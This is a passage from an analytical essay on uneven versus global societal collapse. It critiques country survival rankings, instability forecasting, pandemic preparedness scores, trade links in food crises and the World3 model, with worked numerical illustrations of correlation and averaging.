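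New Zealand's large lead over the other four comes mostly from the division by rank. Australia has the same 13 points, but its final rating is less than a sixth of New Zealand's because it ranks thirteenth in ND-GAIN instead of second. *Climate-prepared countries are losing ground, recent index shows* (Beasley, 2022) lists New Zealand tenth and Iceland ninth. With those ranks, New Zealand's rating would fall from 6.5 to 1.3, barely above Iceland's 1.2, even if its farms and power stations had not changed. Without the cutoff of 10 points, Norway would have come first with a rating of 9, and the top five would also have included New Zealand, Finland, Denmark and Sweden.

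The farmland points are also inconsistent. The United Kingdom got 3 points and Sweden 2, although Sweden has slightly more farmland per person before rounding. With 2 points, the United Kingdom would have missed the shortlist. Canada and the United States have more farmland per person than Ireland but got 4 points to Ireland's 5. One more point each would have put both on the shortlist. The stated test was the area of land per person, although differences in soil and climate could justify some of these choices.

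King and Jones point out that all five countries on the shortlist are islands or island groups with a strong oceanic influence on their climate. This result follows partly from the method, because a country with only 1 point for isolation needed full marks on both other measures to pass.

King and Jones call their method "simple and superficial" and present it as a first screening. Their case for New Zealand and Iceland is stronger when they look at each country in more detail. Both countries have large hydroelectric plants built mainly to supply aluminum smelters. If the smelters closed, New Zealand would have about 800 megawatts to spare and Iceland up to 690, about a quarter of its generating capacity. Iceland could use some of that power to grow food indoors, which it would need to do because it imports much of its food.

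King and Jones assume that each country could keep its power grid running with parts made at home and could replace imported fertilizer and farm machinery. They also exclude large-scale use of liquid fuel from their analysis. All five shortlisted countries are net importers of liquid fuel, while Norway and Canada, which export oil, were not shortlisted.

### Forecasting political crises two years ahead

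Nobody can check the shortlist against events, because the modern global economy has never broken down. But political crises are common enough to test forecasts of them properly. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, built a model to forecast them two years ahead. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) defines a crisis as a civil war, a mass killing by the state, or a sudden change for the worse in political institutions. This includes many events that are not collapses, such as the Greek military coup of 1967.

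They compared 117 crises between 1955 and 2003 with stable countries from the same region and year. After testing many possible causes, they needed only four variables:

- **Type of government.** The riskiest was a partial democracy split into uncompromising factions. Its odds of a crisis were about 37 times those of a full autocracy. Full democracies did not differ significantly from full autocracies.
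- **Infant mortality.** The odds were nearly seven times higher for a country at the 75th percentile of infant mortality than for one at the 25th.
- **Conflict in neighboring countries.** Armed conflict in at least four of them multiplied the odds by 22, though this estimate is very imprecise.
- **Discrimination by the state against a minority.** This roughly doubled the odds.

Average income, ethnic diversity and oil exports did not significantly improve the forecasts once the model included these four variables. A ranking that mostly follows wealth may therefore miss the political divisions that matter most for this kind of crisis.

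The model correctly classified about 80% of both the crises and the stable cases. But a quarter of the cases in the sample were crises, while fewer than 2% of countries enter one in a given year, so the model is less useful than that accuracy suggests. Goldstone and colleagues therefore also tested it on nearly every country that was not already in crisis between 1995 and 2004, treating the riskiest fifth as the model's warnings.

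| Forecast | Crisis began | No crisis began |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

Each count is one country in one year. The model predicted 18 of the 21 crises, but only 7% of its warnings were followed by a crisis in the forecast year. The risk without a warning was 0.3%, so a crisis was about 24 times as likely after a warning. Accuracy is a poor measure for events this rare, because a forecaster who always predicted stability would have been right 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the model, but would have missed every crisis.

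Some false alarms may have been early warnings. In Goldstone and colleagues' sample, almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had a crisis within five years, and nearly 70% did within ten. These rates are probably too high for the world as a whole, because the sample contained so many crises. The model was still right about 75% of the time with a four-year lead. This is much better than the results of the historical studies, but the model predicts only whether a crisis will begin, not how long it will last or whether the state will survive it.

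Another objection, from the political scientist James Vreeland, is that the model might be using violence to predict violence, because the data that identify factional politics take account of low-level violence such as the intimidation of voters. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence to check this, the effect of factional politics barely changed, which answers most of the objection.

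More seriously, the test on 1995–2004 was only partly independent. Goldstone and colleagues recalculated the weights for each forecast using only earlier data, but they had used data up to 2003 to choose the four variables. Four of the 21 crises were not in those data. The model identified three of them, which is encouraging, but four cases are a very small sample.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model over a longer period and found that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a list of the countries most likely to fail needs regular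 testing, and a forecast for the 2050s based on today's risk factors deserves little confidence.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic, which reached almost every country within months, tested such rankings. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both went on to have many deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between index scores and deaths per million people, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths. The correlation was 0.37 for a similar score from the World Health Organization.

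Such early comparisons are unfair to rich countries, which have older populations and count their dead more completely. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues corrected for much of this in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022). They estimated total infections and deaths, including unreported ones, in 177 countries up to September 2021. They then adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, income and population density, and adjusted death rates among the infected for age, obesity and other health risks.

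None of the preparedness indices was meaningfully associated with either outcome, but higher trust was associated with fewer infections. The share of people who said that "most people can be trusted" accounted for 16.5% of the differences in infection rates between countries, and trust in government accounted for 7.4%. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that the world might have had 40% fewer infections if trust between people had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark, and 13% fewer if trust in government had been.

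These estimates hold only if trust itself reduced infections. Trust between people is lower where inequality and corruption are higher, so its link with infections may partly reflect those conditions. Vaccination is a plausible mechanism, since countries with more trust also had higher vaccination rates, at least among the richer countries where vaccines were widely available. But about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Bulgaria had more than 4 COVID-19 deaths per 1,000 people, while neighboring Turkey had 2 or fewer. The damage was clearly uneven, but the scores experts had prepared in advance would not have predicted where it would be worst.

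Later studies are kinder to the preparedness scores:

- Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55).
- Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more completely. After correcting for this and for age, they found that a 10% higher score went with a death rate about 10% lower after 300 days, although the result was of borderline statistical significance.
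- Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared deaths from all causes in 59 countries with the number expected from earlier years. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths.

Jang and colleagues' result largely disappeared when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately. Advanced economies had higher scores (58 on average, compared with 47) and fewer excess deaths, but within each group the scores predicted deaths poorly. The index seems to have measured mainly how developed a country was. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real but modest effect harder to detect. They also used the index's 2021 edition, so their study doesn't show that pre-pandemic scores would have predicted deaths.

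The date of the comparison may explain some of the disagreement. Goldschmidt's correlation changed sign within about a year, so a country that looked like a failure in mid-2020 could look fairly successful by mid-2021.

### Shocks that stop trade

During the pandemic, ships still carried food, fuel and medicines, and companies in a few countries made vaccines for much of the world. The political crises in the Task Force's data also happened while most other countries were working normally. These tests therefore concern ordinary fragility, the risk that one country breaks down or copes badly while world trade continues. A nuclear winter or a long worldwide power failure could remove much of what gives rich countries their high scores.

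Singapore shows how large the difference could be. It ranked seventh in the version of ND-GAIN that King and Jones used, and it deserves a high rank as long as it can buy food. But it has only about 7 km² of farmland for 5.9 million people, or a little over one square meter each. ND-GAIN lowers a country's score for depending on imported food and energy, but a country that went from no dependence to complete dependence on both would lose less than 3 points out of 100.

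Some things that raise a country's ND-GAIN score could become weaknesses. Fertilizer and irrigation help farmers cope with a drier climate, but the farms that depend on them most lost the most in Moersdorf and colleagues' simulation of a world without electricity and industry.

Starting with ND-GAIN also affected which countries King and Jones shortlisted. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands rank too low in the index to make its top 20, although Boyd and Wilson found that both could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter. The United Kingdom made the shortlist, but it would lose 94% of its food per person in such a winter.

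Other parts of the scores would probably still be useful. An honest civil service and people who trust one another would make it easier to ration food and keep order, whatever had caused the shortage. Norway might manage its limited farmland much better than a country with more land and a corrupt government. But a good government can only share out the food that exists, so an index for a world without trade would need to treat food as a minimum requirement instead of averaging it with the other measures.

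## Whether links between regions spread collapse or prevent it

Trade is the main reason a country with a failed harvest doesn't starve, but it can also spread a disaster from abroad to a country whose own harvest was fine. The argument that collapse would be uneven holds only if the links between regions are too weak to erase their differences. If links could bring down regions that would have survived alone, good farmland or an honest government would protect a country much less than the rankings suggest.

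### Kemp's argument for a global collapse

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case that a modern collapse would be global. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) defines societal collapse as the breakdown of government, economy and population together, fairly quickly and for a long time. He accepts that past collapses were uneven. A woman born in a market town in Roman Britain in 360 CE could have lived to see a country without large towns, coins or Roman soldiers. An aristocrat in southern France in the same years would have seen little change except in who collected the taxes.

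Kemp expects the next collapse to be different. Penguin's summary of his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) describes it as likely to be "global, swift and irreversible". Kemp sees today's world as a single interconnected power structure, the "Global Goliath", according to Wismayer's profile of him, *Humanity's Endgame*. He compares its growth to climbing a ladder that has lost its rungs, so the higher people climb, the further they would fall.

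In an earlier essay for Aeon, Kemp gave several reasons for this view:

- **Dependence.** A blackout in New York in 1977 led to arson and the arrest of 4,500 looters, but a power cut in 1877 would hardly have bothered anyone.
- **Lost skills.** Few people today could live off the land or make basic goods, so recovery would be harder.
- **Weapons.** The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell.
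- **Networks.** Links between banks at first spread losses thinly enough for each bank to bear, but past some point they spread failure instead.

Only the argument about networks directly explains why a collapse would spread. Dependence and lost skills would make a collapse worse wherever it happened, but losing electricity in one country doesn't cut off the supply in the next. A collapse could spread across borders if weapons were used, though the Soviet Union broke up without a nuclear war.

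Kemp also accepts that links now protect individual states. Failed states rarely stay failed for long, because other governments and companies have an interest in restoring them. In his view, a lasting collapse would therefore take a shock to the whole system at once. This makes the theory hard to test, because a long period with few state collapses could mean either that the world is safe or that it is building up to a single large failure.

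Stephen Harold Riggins, in Peace Magazine's review of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), considers the part about the future the weakest in the book. He thinks Kemp contradicts his own claim that "the modern world is simply an intensification of the past". If a modern collapse would be unlike any earlier one, the history of earlier ones is a poor guide to it. Kemp could answer that the causes stay the same while the scale changes, but his evidence for the change of scale can't come from the 300 or so states in his database, since none of them belonged to a fully global economy. Peace Magazine also reports his estimate of a 20 to 50% chance of global collapse before 2100, which has to be a judgment because there are no past cases to count.

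Kemp says the Late Bronze Age was in many ways a small-scale version of the modern world, because its kingdoms had close political and trade ties. But even this parallel, his closest from history, is mixed, because the network took up to a century to break down and the Phoenicians prospered while the Hittite Empire disappeared.

### Synchronous failure

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) gives a more detailed account of how a crisis could become global. It starts from three long-term trends. People use far more of the planet's resources than they used to, the connections between economies have become denser and faster, and countries increasingly rely on the same institutions, crops and technologies.

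In the first stage of such a crisis, stress builds slowly in separate systems, such as energy and finance, until it exceeds what each can withstand. Triggers then set off crises in several of them at nearly the same time. In the second stage, these crises combine and spread quickly through the network.

Their main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Demand for oil had grown for years while many older fields declined. Cheap credit had inflated house prices and left banks with debts whose risks few people understood. The price of oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June. US gasoline passed $4 a gallon, and many people in distant suburbs could no longer afford both the commute and the mortgage. Defaults rose, the securities based on those mortgages lost their value, and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, banks stopped trusting one another. World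 trade collapsed, and by the end of the year oil cost less than $50 a barrel.

The link from gasoline to mortgages is the least certain step, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues concede that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the crisis. The crisis was certainly fast and global, but it did not hit every country equally hard. Armenia's economy shrank sharply in 2009, while Tajikistan's still grew. The rescue also depended on links between countries, since central banks coordinated to supply trillions of dollars. In this theory, a "crisis" is any sudden event that seriously harms many people, so 2008 counts as a synchronous failure although it caused no worldwide loss of order or basic supplies.

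In the past, a society in crisis could usually draw on money, goods and knowledge from unaffected places, as Somalia and Tajikistan did after 1990. Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that tight coupling leaves fewer such places. Having less outside help would weaken even a region that had suffered little direct damage.

They also consider the objection that crises have often made societies more inventive, and that science and fast communication now help people respond. They reply that the outcome depends on whether the ability to solve problems grows faster than the problems themselves, and that nobody can be sure it will. This is reasonable, but it weakens the prediction of synchronous failure to a warning that it could happen. They also acknowledge that denser connections can help repair a local failure by bringing in supplies from nearby.

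In *Global polycrisis* (2024), Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues distinguish three ways crises can become synchronized. Several systems may be under the same stress, such as a warming climate. One crisis may set off another. Or two crises may keep making each other worse, as when debt weakens a government and that weakness raises its borrowing costs. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) offers one type of diagram for tracing how crises set each other off and another for tracing the feedbacks.

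Cutting links between regions would not protect them from a stress they share. A drought that covers two countries hurts both even if they never trade, and without trade neither could buy what it lacks from abroad. The "systems" in this framework are sectors such as food, energy and finance, not regions, so a crisis can affect all three and still do most of its damage in a few countries.

### How correlation removes the safety of numbers

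A standard formula shows how much difference synchrony makes. Suppose the world has n regions of equal size, and each region's harvest varies by s around its normal level (s is the standard deviation, a measure of typical yearly variation). If every pair of regions has the same correlation c, the variance of their average harvest is

(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)c],

and its square root is the typical variation of the average. With ten regions and an s of 10%:

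| Correlation between regions | Typical variation of the average | Number of independent regions that would vary as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

If the regions are independent, good harvests in some places offset bad ones elsewhere. If their harvests have a correlation of 0.5, most of that protection is lost and adding regions barely helps. The combined harvest of a thousand regions would still vary by 7.1%.

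A link between regions can make them more alike and still reduce the danger of collapse. Suppose the ten regions share their harvests equally. They all have the same amount of food, so the correlation between their food supplies is 1. But the world's total harvest is no more variable than before, and each region's food supply is steadier than it would be from its own harvest alone.

Now suppose that harvests have a correlation of 0.5 and follow a bell curve, and that a region fails if its food supply drops more than 15% below normal.

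| Chance in any year | Each region lives on its own harvest | All regions share equally |
|---|---|---|
| A particular region fails | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| All ten fail together | 0.06% | 2.2% |

Sharing cuts each region's risk by about two-thirds, but it makes a simultaneous failure about 34 times as likely. Trade therefore makes each country safer, while keeping harvests separate makes it more likely that some country would be left to help the others. If harvests were independent, this trade-off would almost vanish, because the chance of failure with sharing would be about one in a million a year.

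These numbers are an illustration. Real regions differ in size, and trade never shares food equally between them. The correlation may also rise in the worst years, when a single cause such as a volcanic eruption affects every region.

### Volatility in Brazilian populations

Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, applied the same formula to people instead of regions. They used census figures from 1749 to 2023 for 228 indigenous populations in Brazil and calculated growth rates for 1,353 periods between counts. If births, deaths and moves were independent, the volatility of a population's growth should fall with the square root of its size, so growth in a population of 10,000 would be a tenth as volatile as in one of 100.

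Hamilton and Walker sorted the growth rates into 13 groups by population size and measured the spread in each. Volatility fell with roughly the fourth root of population size, rather than the square root expected if individuals were independent. At that rate, a population 100 times as large would be only about three times as steady. They estimate that a community of 400 people fluctuates as if it had only about 20 independent members. An average correlation of 0.05 between individuals would be enough to produce this effect.

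Hamilton and Walker attribute the correlation to the way people live. Families share food, use the same land and catch the same diseases. After contact with outsiders, measles and influenza killed many people at once. They call the result a paradox, since cooperation protects individuals from everyday bad luck but ties their fates together. The sharing example suggests that this is only partly right. Pooling food makes people's fortunes more alike without adding to the total risk, whereas an epidemic that spreads through the same social ties does add to it.

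The study infers the correlation from how slowly volatility falls, but other things could slow the fall too. If census takers miscount by 10% in both large and small communities, the errors add the same apparent volatility to both. Lasting differences in growth between peoples would have a similar effect. Hamilton and Walker also use "collapse" to mean a sudden fall in population from which recovery is unlikely, a narrower meaning than the loss of order and basic supplies.

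Hamilton and Walker's data can't on their own support extending the result to regions of the world. The same arithmetic applies, but the correlation has to come from evidence about regions. Hamilton and Walker suggest that large societies become synchronized through shared staple crops, markets and central institutions, but they offer no measurements of this.

### Booms and busts over the Holocene

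In their 2018 paper *Synchronization of energy consumption by human societies throughout the Holocene*, Jacob Freeman and colleagues used radiocarbon dates as a rough measure of how much energy past societies had consumed since the last ice age. They found that energy consumption in distant places rose and fell together more than would be expected by chance. They propose that social ties synchronized neighboring societies, while societies much farther apart became synchronized because they were all moving toward economies that used more energy.

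If so, some of the synchrony arose without direct links. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* supports a different common cause. It finds similarly timed population booms and busts on several continents and connects them to changes in climate stability. A stable period of 150 to 350 years let populations grow dense, which left them more sensitive when conditions changed. The study describes its results outside Europe as less certain because they rest on fewer dates and lack an independent check.

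Errors in converting radiocarbon measurements into calendar years are a particular problem for both studies. A distortion in the standard conversion affects the same centuries in every region that uses it, which can create false synchrony unless researchers correct for it. The cycles are also so long that two societies could be in the same downturn and collapse a hundred years apart, so this evidence doesn't support the idea of a worldwide collapse within a few years.

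### Two models with opposite results

Two simulations of linked societies appear to contradict each other. In *Coupled societies are more robust against collapse* (2017), Sabin Roman, Seth Bullock and Markus Brede modelled a society that harvests a renewable resource and turns part of it into goods that it can store as wealth. The society collapses if it extracts the resource faster than a critical rate. They fitted the model to Easter Island, then connected two such islands so that people, goods and resources could move between them. The linked islands could survive under a significantly wider range of conditions than isolated ones, provided that both social and environmental quantities could flow between them.

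In 2019 Zachary Dockstader, Chris Bauch and Madhur Anand reached the opposite result in *Interconnections accelerate collapse in a socio-ecological metapopulation*. In their model, populations live on separate patches of land where resources regrow. Each population harvests its own patch, but takes from the others when its own resources run short. Collapse came sooner and under more conditions than when populations could harvest only their own patches. Connecting more patches made the collapse more sudden and severe.

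The two models differ mainly in what the links do. In the model by Roman and colleagues, movement can ease the pressure on a depleted island, because people leave or resources flow in. In the other model, a population that has exhausted its own land can keep growing by using its neighbors' land. It can therefore put off consuming less, but it uses up its neighbors' reserves in the meantime.

The invented granary example can reproduce both results. Suppose two regions of equal size each have a buffer of 30% of a year's food and share everything once linked.

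| Yearly balance of the two regions | Without links | With full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| One is short by 3%, the other has 4% to spare | The first runs out after 10 years, the second never does | Neither runs out |
| One is short by 6%, the other by 1% | They run out after 5 and 30 years | Both run out after about 8.6 years |

In the first case, the surplus covers the shortage, and the link saves one region without seriously harming the other. In the second, the link delays the weaker region's failure by less than four years but brings the stronger one's forward by more than twenty, so the two fail together instead of many years apart.

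The second region might have used those twenty years to adapt. The first might also have learned to cope during its four extra years, in which case sharing would have saved both. Neither simulation is enough to determine whether links between real countries would spread collapse or prevent it, because governments can change or close those links in a crisis.

### Export bans and food prices

Governments often do this with food. World food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Homer-Dixon and colleagues list bad weather, biofuels and expensive oil among the causes, and report that export bans by several important producers then made the rise worse.

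Rice prices soared even though the world had no serious shortage of rice. India and Vietnam restricted exports to protect their own consumers, importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy what was left, and the export price roughly tripled within about six months. Small restrictions could have a large effect because only about 7% of the world's rice crossed a border at the time. If exporters keep back 2% of the world's harvest in such a market, importers lose more than a quarter of the rice they buy from abroad. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own markets caused about 45% of the rise in rice prices and 30% of the rise in wheat prices.

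Poor people in importing countries suffered most. Riots broke out in dozens of cities, and Haiti's prime minister lost his job. Fear had driven the price of rice up, so the price began to fall once Japan indicated that it would release rice from its stores, even before much of that rice had been shipped.

In 2022 the shock was also physical. Russia invaded Ukraine in February and blocked its Black Sea ports. The two countries had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's food price index reached a record in March. Indonesia stopped exporting palm oil in April, and India banned most wheat exports in May after a heat wave. But other exporters had grain to sell, and a deal in July reopened some of Ukraine's ports. By December the index was slightly below its level of a year earlier.

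Sri Lanka was one of the worst-hit countries. It was already short of foreign currency after losing tourism, cutting taxes and imposing a disastrous ban on chemical fertilizer. When import prices jumped, it ran out of money for fuel and medicine. It defaulted on its debts in the spring, and its president fled in July. Modern economies rarely break down faster than this without a war inside the country. Sri Lanka's links to other countries brought part of the shock, but they also provided much of the rescue. The state survived partly because India lent it around $4 billion and the International Monetary Fund followed with a loan of about $3 billion.

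India restricted rice exports again in July 2023, when it supplied about 40% of the world total. Rice prices rose to their highest level in about fifteen years, but India had large stocks and lifted the main ban in September 2024. The world still had enough food in each of these episodes, so they show that fear can spread a shortage quickly, but not what exporters would do if they were short of food themselves.

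### Failed harvests in several regions at once

That would become more likely if several major farming regions had bad weather in the same year. In *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure* (2020), Franziska Gaupp and colleagues combined harvest data with statistics on extreme weather in the main producing regions. They found that the risk of simultaneous failure rose for wheat, maize and soybeans between 1967–1990 and 1991–2012, but fell for rice.

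They also found that connections between weather in distant places could raise or lower global risk. A climate pattern that brings drought to one region may bring good rain to another, which is a negative correlation in the formula. If two regions each vary by 10%, their average varies by 7.1% when they are independent, but by only 5% when their correlation is −0.5. Trade between two such regions is especially valuable, because each is likely to have food when the other needs it.

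A much larger loss could break the trade network. Florian Jehn and colleagues simulated this for wheat, maize, soybeans and rice in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025). They compared a nuclear winter caused by 37 million tonnes of soot with a worldwide loss of infrastructure that destroyed the same amount of food overall. Most countries lost 50 to 100% of their imports in the nuclear winter and 25 to 50% after the loss of infrastructure.

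The difference came from where the harvests failed. Nuclear winter hits many of the biggest exporters hardest, while the loss of infrastructure spreads the damage more evenly. A less uniform shock can therefore do more harm to trade if it strikes the few countries that feed many others. The variance formula does not capture this because it gives all regions equal weight.

Losing imports also affects countries very unequally. A country that imports 5% of its food loses only that 5% if all its imports stop, while one that imports 60% loses 30% of its food if its imports fall by half. The simulation models how lost harvests reduce existing trade, so panic buying and export bans would add to the losses.

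### When links cushion and when they transmit

Links protect a region most reliably when its trouble is local and its partners have resources to spare. These conditions held in nearly every state breakdown since 1990. Links become less likely to prevent collapse and more likely to spread it once the shortage exceeds the combined surplus and reserves of all other regions. More trade can then change who goes without and how soon, but it can't make up the shortage.

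When a few exporters supply most of a food, a smaller shock is enough to make trade spread shortages instead of relieving them. A country that buys wheat from ten suppliers can replace one of them, but the importers that depended on Indian rice in 2023 had few alternatives of similar size. Public reserves raise the size of the shock required, because an exporter with full granaries has less reason to restrict exports and an importer with reserves has time to find other suppliers.

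Harm also tends to arrive before help, even when there is enough help, because a rumor or a withdrawal of credit can cross the world in minutes while a grain ship takes weeks. A country that could survive a year of high prices may still fail in the first two months if it has no food stocks or foreign currency.

Even with these links, a large shock would not automatically cause a worldwide collapse. Links alone would bring down Australia, for example, only if it lost something it couldn't replace, such as liquid fuel, before it could reorganize around its large food surplus. Countries that import most of their food could fail within months of losing their suppliers. That would resemble the broken world scenario more than a global collapse, at least at first. The swift, global collapse that Kemp forecasts would require, beyond dense trade, a shock that damages most regions directly or the loss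 of a supply that almost none of them can do without.

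## Global collapse models and what they lose by averaging

The best-known computer model of worldwide collapse is World3, which was the basis for the 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth*. It has one population, one food supply and one level of pollution for the whole planet, so it cannot show whether some places would fail before others. Researchers still compare it with new data, and several have concluded that the world is close to one of its paths toward decline. How much this conclusion applies to Canada or Mali depends on what modelers lose by averaging such places together.

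### How World3 produces a collapse

The Club of Rome, an international group of business people, academics and civil servants, backed the project that built the World3 model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dennis Meadows led the team, which used system dynamics, a method for simulating how stocks such as people or factories change through feedbacks and delays. According to *Groping in the Dark* (1982), Donella Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann's history of the first global models, World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution.

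Population and capital drive the growth, and the other three sectors limit it. More people have more children, and more factories produce more machines for new factories, so both grow exponentially until something limits them. Farmland is finite, and each additional investment in it raises harvests by less. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests, and once enough has built up, the environment absorbs it more slowly. As the best deposits run out, each ton of metal or oil takes more capital to extract.

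The last of these limits causes the collapse in the model's standard run, which continues the values and policies of 1900 to 1970. The model allocates industrial output to resource extraction first, because all production would stop without resources. Consumer goods come next, then food and services, and new factories get whatever remains. As extraction takes more of the output, the remainder shrinks until it can no longer replace worn-out machines. Industrial output then falls, farms get fewer supplies, and the death rate rises. In the 1972 book, industry and population peak and decline in the first half of the twenty-first century.

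Growth can overshoot its limits because pollutants take years to do their damage, a young population keeps growing for decades after birth rates fall, and people need time to notice a problem and change their habits. Without these delays, growth could level off, so limits alone would not cause a collapse. Suppose the world could sustain consumption of 100 units a year, and consumption grows by 2% a year until people react. If they react five years after passing the limit, consumption has reached 110 and must fall by 9%. If they react after 20 years, it has reached 149. If the excess has meanwhile worn out soils and lowered the sustainable level to 80, consumption must fall by 46%.

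The MIT team found this pattern hard to avoid. When they doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. A stable world required a combination of cleaner technology, smaller families and a halt to industrial growth. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a review by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, this combination worked if it began in 1975 but came too late if it began in 2000.

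In World3, "collapse" means a sharp fall in population and industrial output, which is different from losing security, law and basic supplies. The model has no governments that could fail, and no regions. When a survey asked modelers how they kept their regions consistent, Donella Meadows, who had worked on World3, answered that it didn't have any.

A model with one average food supply in effect treats food as if it were shared equally, so everyone fails together or not at all, as in the earlier example of shared harvests. World3 therefore can't provide evidence that a collapse would happen everywhere at once, because its structure rules out any other kind.

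### Checks against fifty years of data

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with real figures for ten variables, including births, deaths, food and industrial output.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Result in the model | Fit with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse from scarce resources | Intermediate |
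| Business as usual 2 | Twice as many resources | Collapse from pollution | Closest (tied) |
| Comprehensive technology | Exceptionally fast technical progress as well | Moderate declines as technology becomes costly | Closest (tied) |
| Stabilized world | Technology plus a shift away from material growth | No collapse | Weakest |

Two scenarios tied for the closest fit to the data, although only one ends in collapse. *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington's summary for the Club of Rome, explains that for several variables the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020, so data up to 2019 couldn't distinguish them. Even the stabilized world scenario often fit fairly closely. A scenario's good fit so far is therefore weak evidence about what comes next.

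Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted the model to fit the data. They selected 35 of its parameters and had a computer vary them one at a time, keeping each change that reduced the gap between the simulation and 50 years of observations. In essence, they measured the gap as

error = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of the data.

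Recalibration reduced the combined error for eight variables by 18%, but the model still collapses, with scarce resources causing a decline that begins between 2024 and 2030.

The improvement was uneven, however. The error for human welfare doubled, and the error for food rose slightly. Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe, so a computer search for the best fit to world totals can evidently settle on wrong values. The delay before pollution takes effect grew from 20 years to more than 110, and the share of working-age people in the labor force rose from 75% to an impossible 102%.

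The checks also differ on the cause of a collapse. Graham Turner's earlier comparisons found that business as usual fit best. Herrington then found a better fit for the version with twice the resources, but Nebel and colleagues later put business as usual slightly ahead. The cause matters more for regions than for the world as a whole. Scarce fuel would hurt importers first, whereas pollution in the form of climate change would first hurt places that are already hot. Two scenarios with similar world totals could therefore put different countries in danger.

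No agency publishes a global index of industrial production, so Herrington built one by averaging national indices, giving more weight to countries with more manufacturing. Nebel and colleagues did the same. The averaging removed the differences between countries that the national data contained.

Turner's first comparison covered 1970 to 2000, during which the Soviet Union broke up and Somalia lost its central government. The standard run still fit the world data better than the other scenarios he tested. A model can therefore match world totals even while individual states collapse, so we can't use a good match to rule out local collapses or predict where the next one will happen.

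Nebel and colleagues accept much of this. They warn against drawing conclusions from the curves after the peak, because a collapse would change the social and economic relationships that World3 holds constant. They add that regional differences then become too great for such highly averaged variables to represent.

### Two illustrations of what averages hide

In a hypothetical world, ten regions each produce a tenth of total output, and each eventually loses 60% of its output. How fast they fall varies, and so does whether they fall at the same time.

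| What happens | Yearly fall in world output, in points of the original level | Duration | What people in one region experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fast collapses, one after another | 1.2 | 50 years | A 60% loss in five years, after a wait of 0 to 45 years |
| Ten slow declines at the same time | 1.2 | 50 years | A 60% loss spread over 50 years |
| Ten fast collapses at the same time | 12 | 5 years | A 60% loss in five years, with no intact region to help |

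In the first case, one region's collapse removes 6% of world output (60% of a tenth) over five years, or 1.2 percentage points a year. The next collapse begins as soon as that one ends, so the world total falls smoothly for half a century. During its collapse, each region loses output ten times as fast as the regions in the second case, even though the world total is the same in both cases every year. Anyone who saw only that total would call the first case a gradual decline and might expect people to adapt to it.

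In the first case, the last region to collapse has 45 years to prepare, and for most of that time other regions could help its neighbors. A policy suited to slow decline everywhere, such as gradually moving to hardier crops, would come too late for the first region to collapse but might be right for the last.

Averaging can also mislead when failure depends on a threshold. Suppose a society fails when its food supply falls by 30% or more. If one of two equal-sized regions loses 40% of its food and the other loses none, the average loss is 20%, so a model that uses the average shows no failure even though one region has failed. If the first region loses 70% instead, the average is 35%, and the model shows both regions failing even though one has lost nothing.

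The effect is easier to see with many regions. Suppose regional losses follow a bell curve centered on the world average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Average loss of food | Regions that fail | Result in a model that uses only the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | No failure |
| 20% | 16% | No failure |
| 30% | 50% | On the threshold |
| 35% | 69% | Everyone fails |
| 40% | 84% | Everyone fails |

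Averaging can therefore mislead about the speed of collapse in two opposite ways. Adding up regional output after the fact makes a series of abrupt collapses look smooth. Putting an average into a model with a threshold instead makes a long series of failures look like one sudden event.

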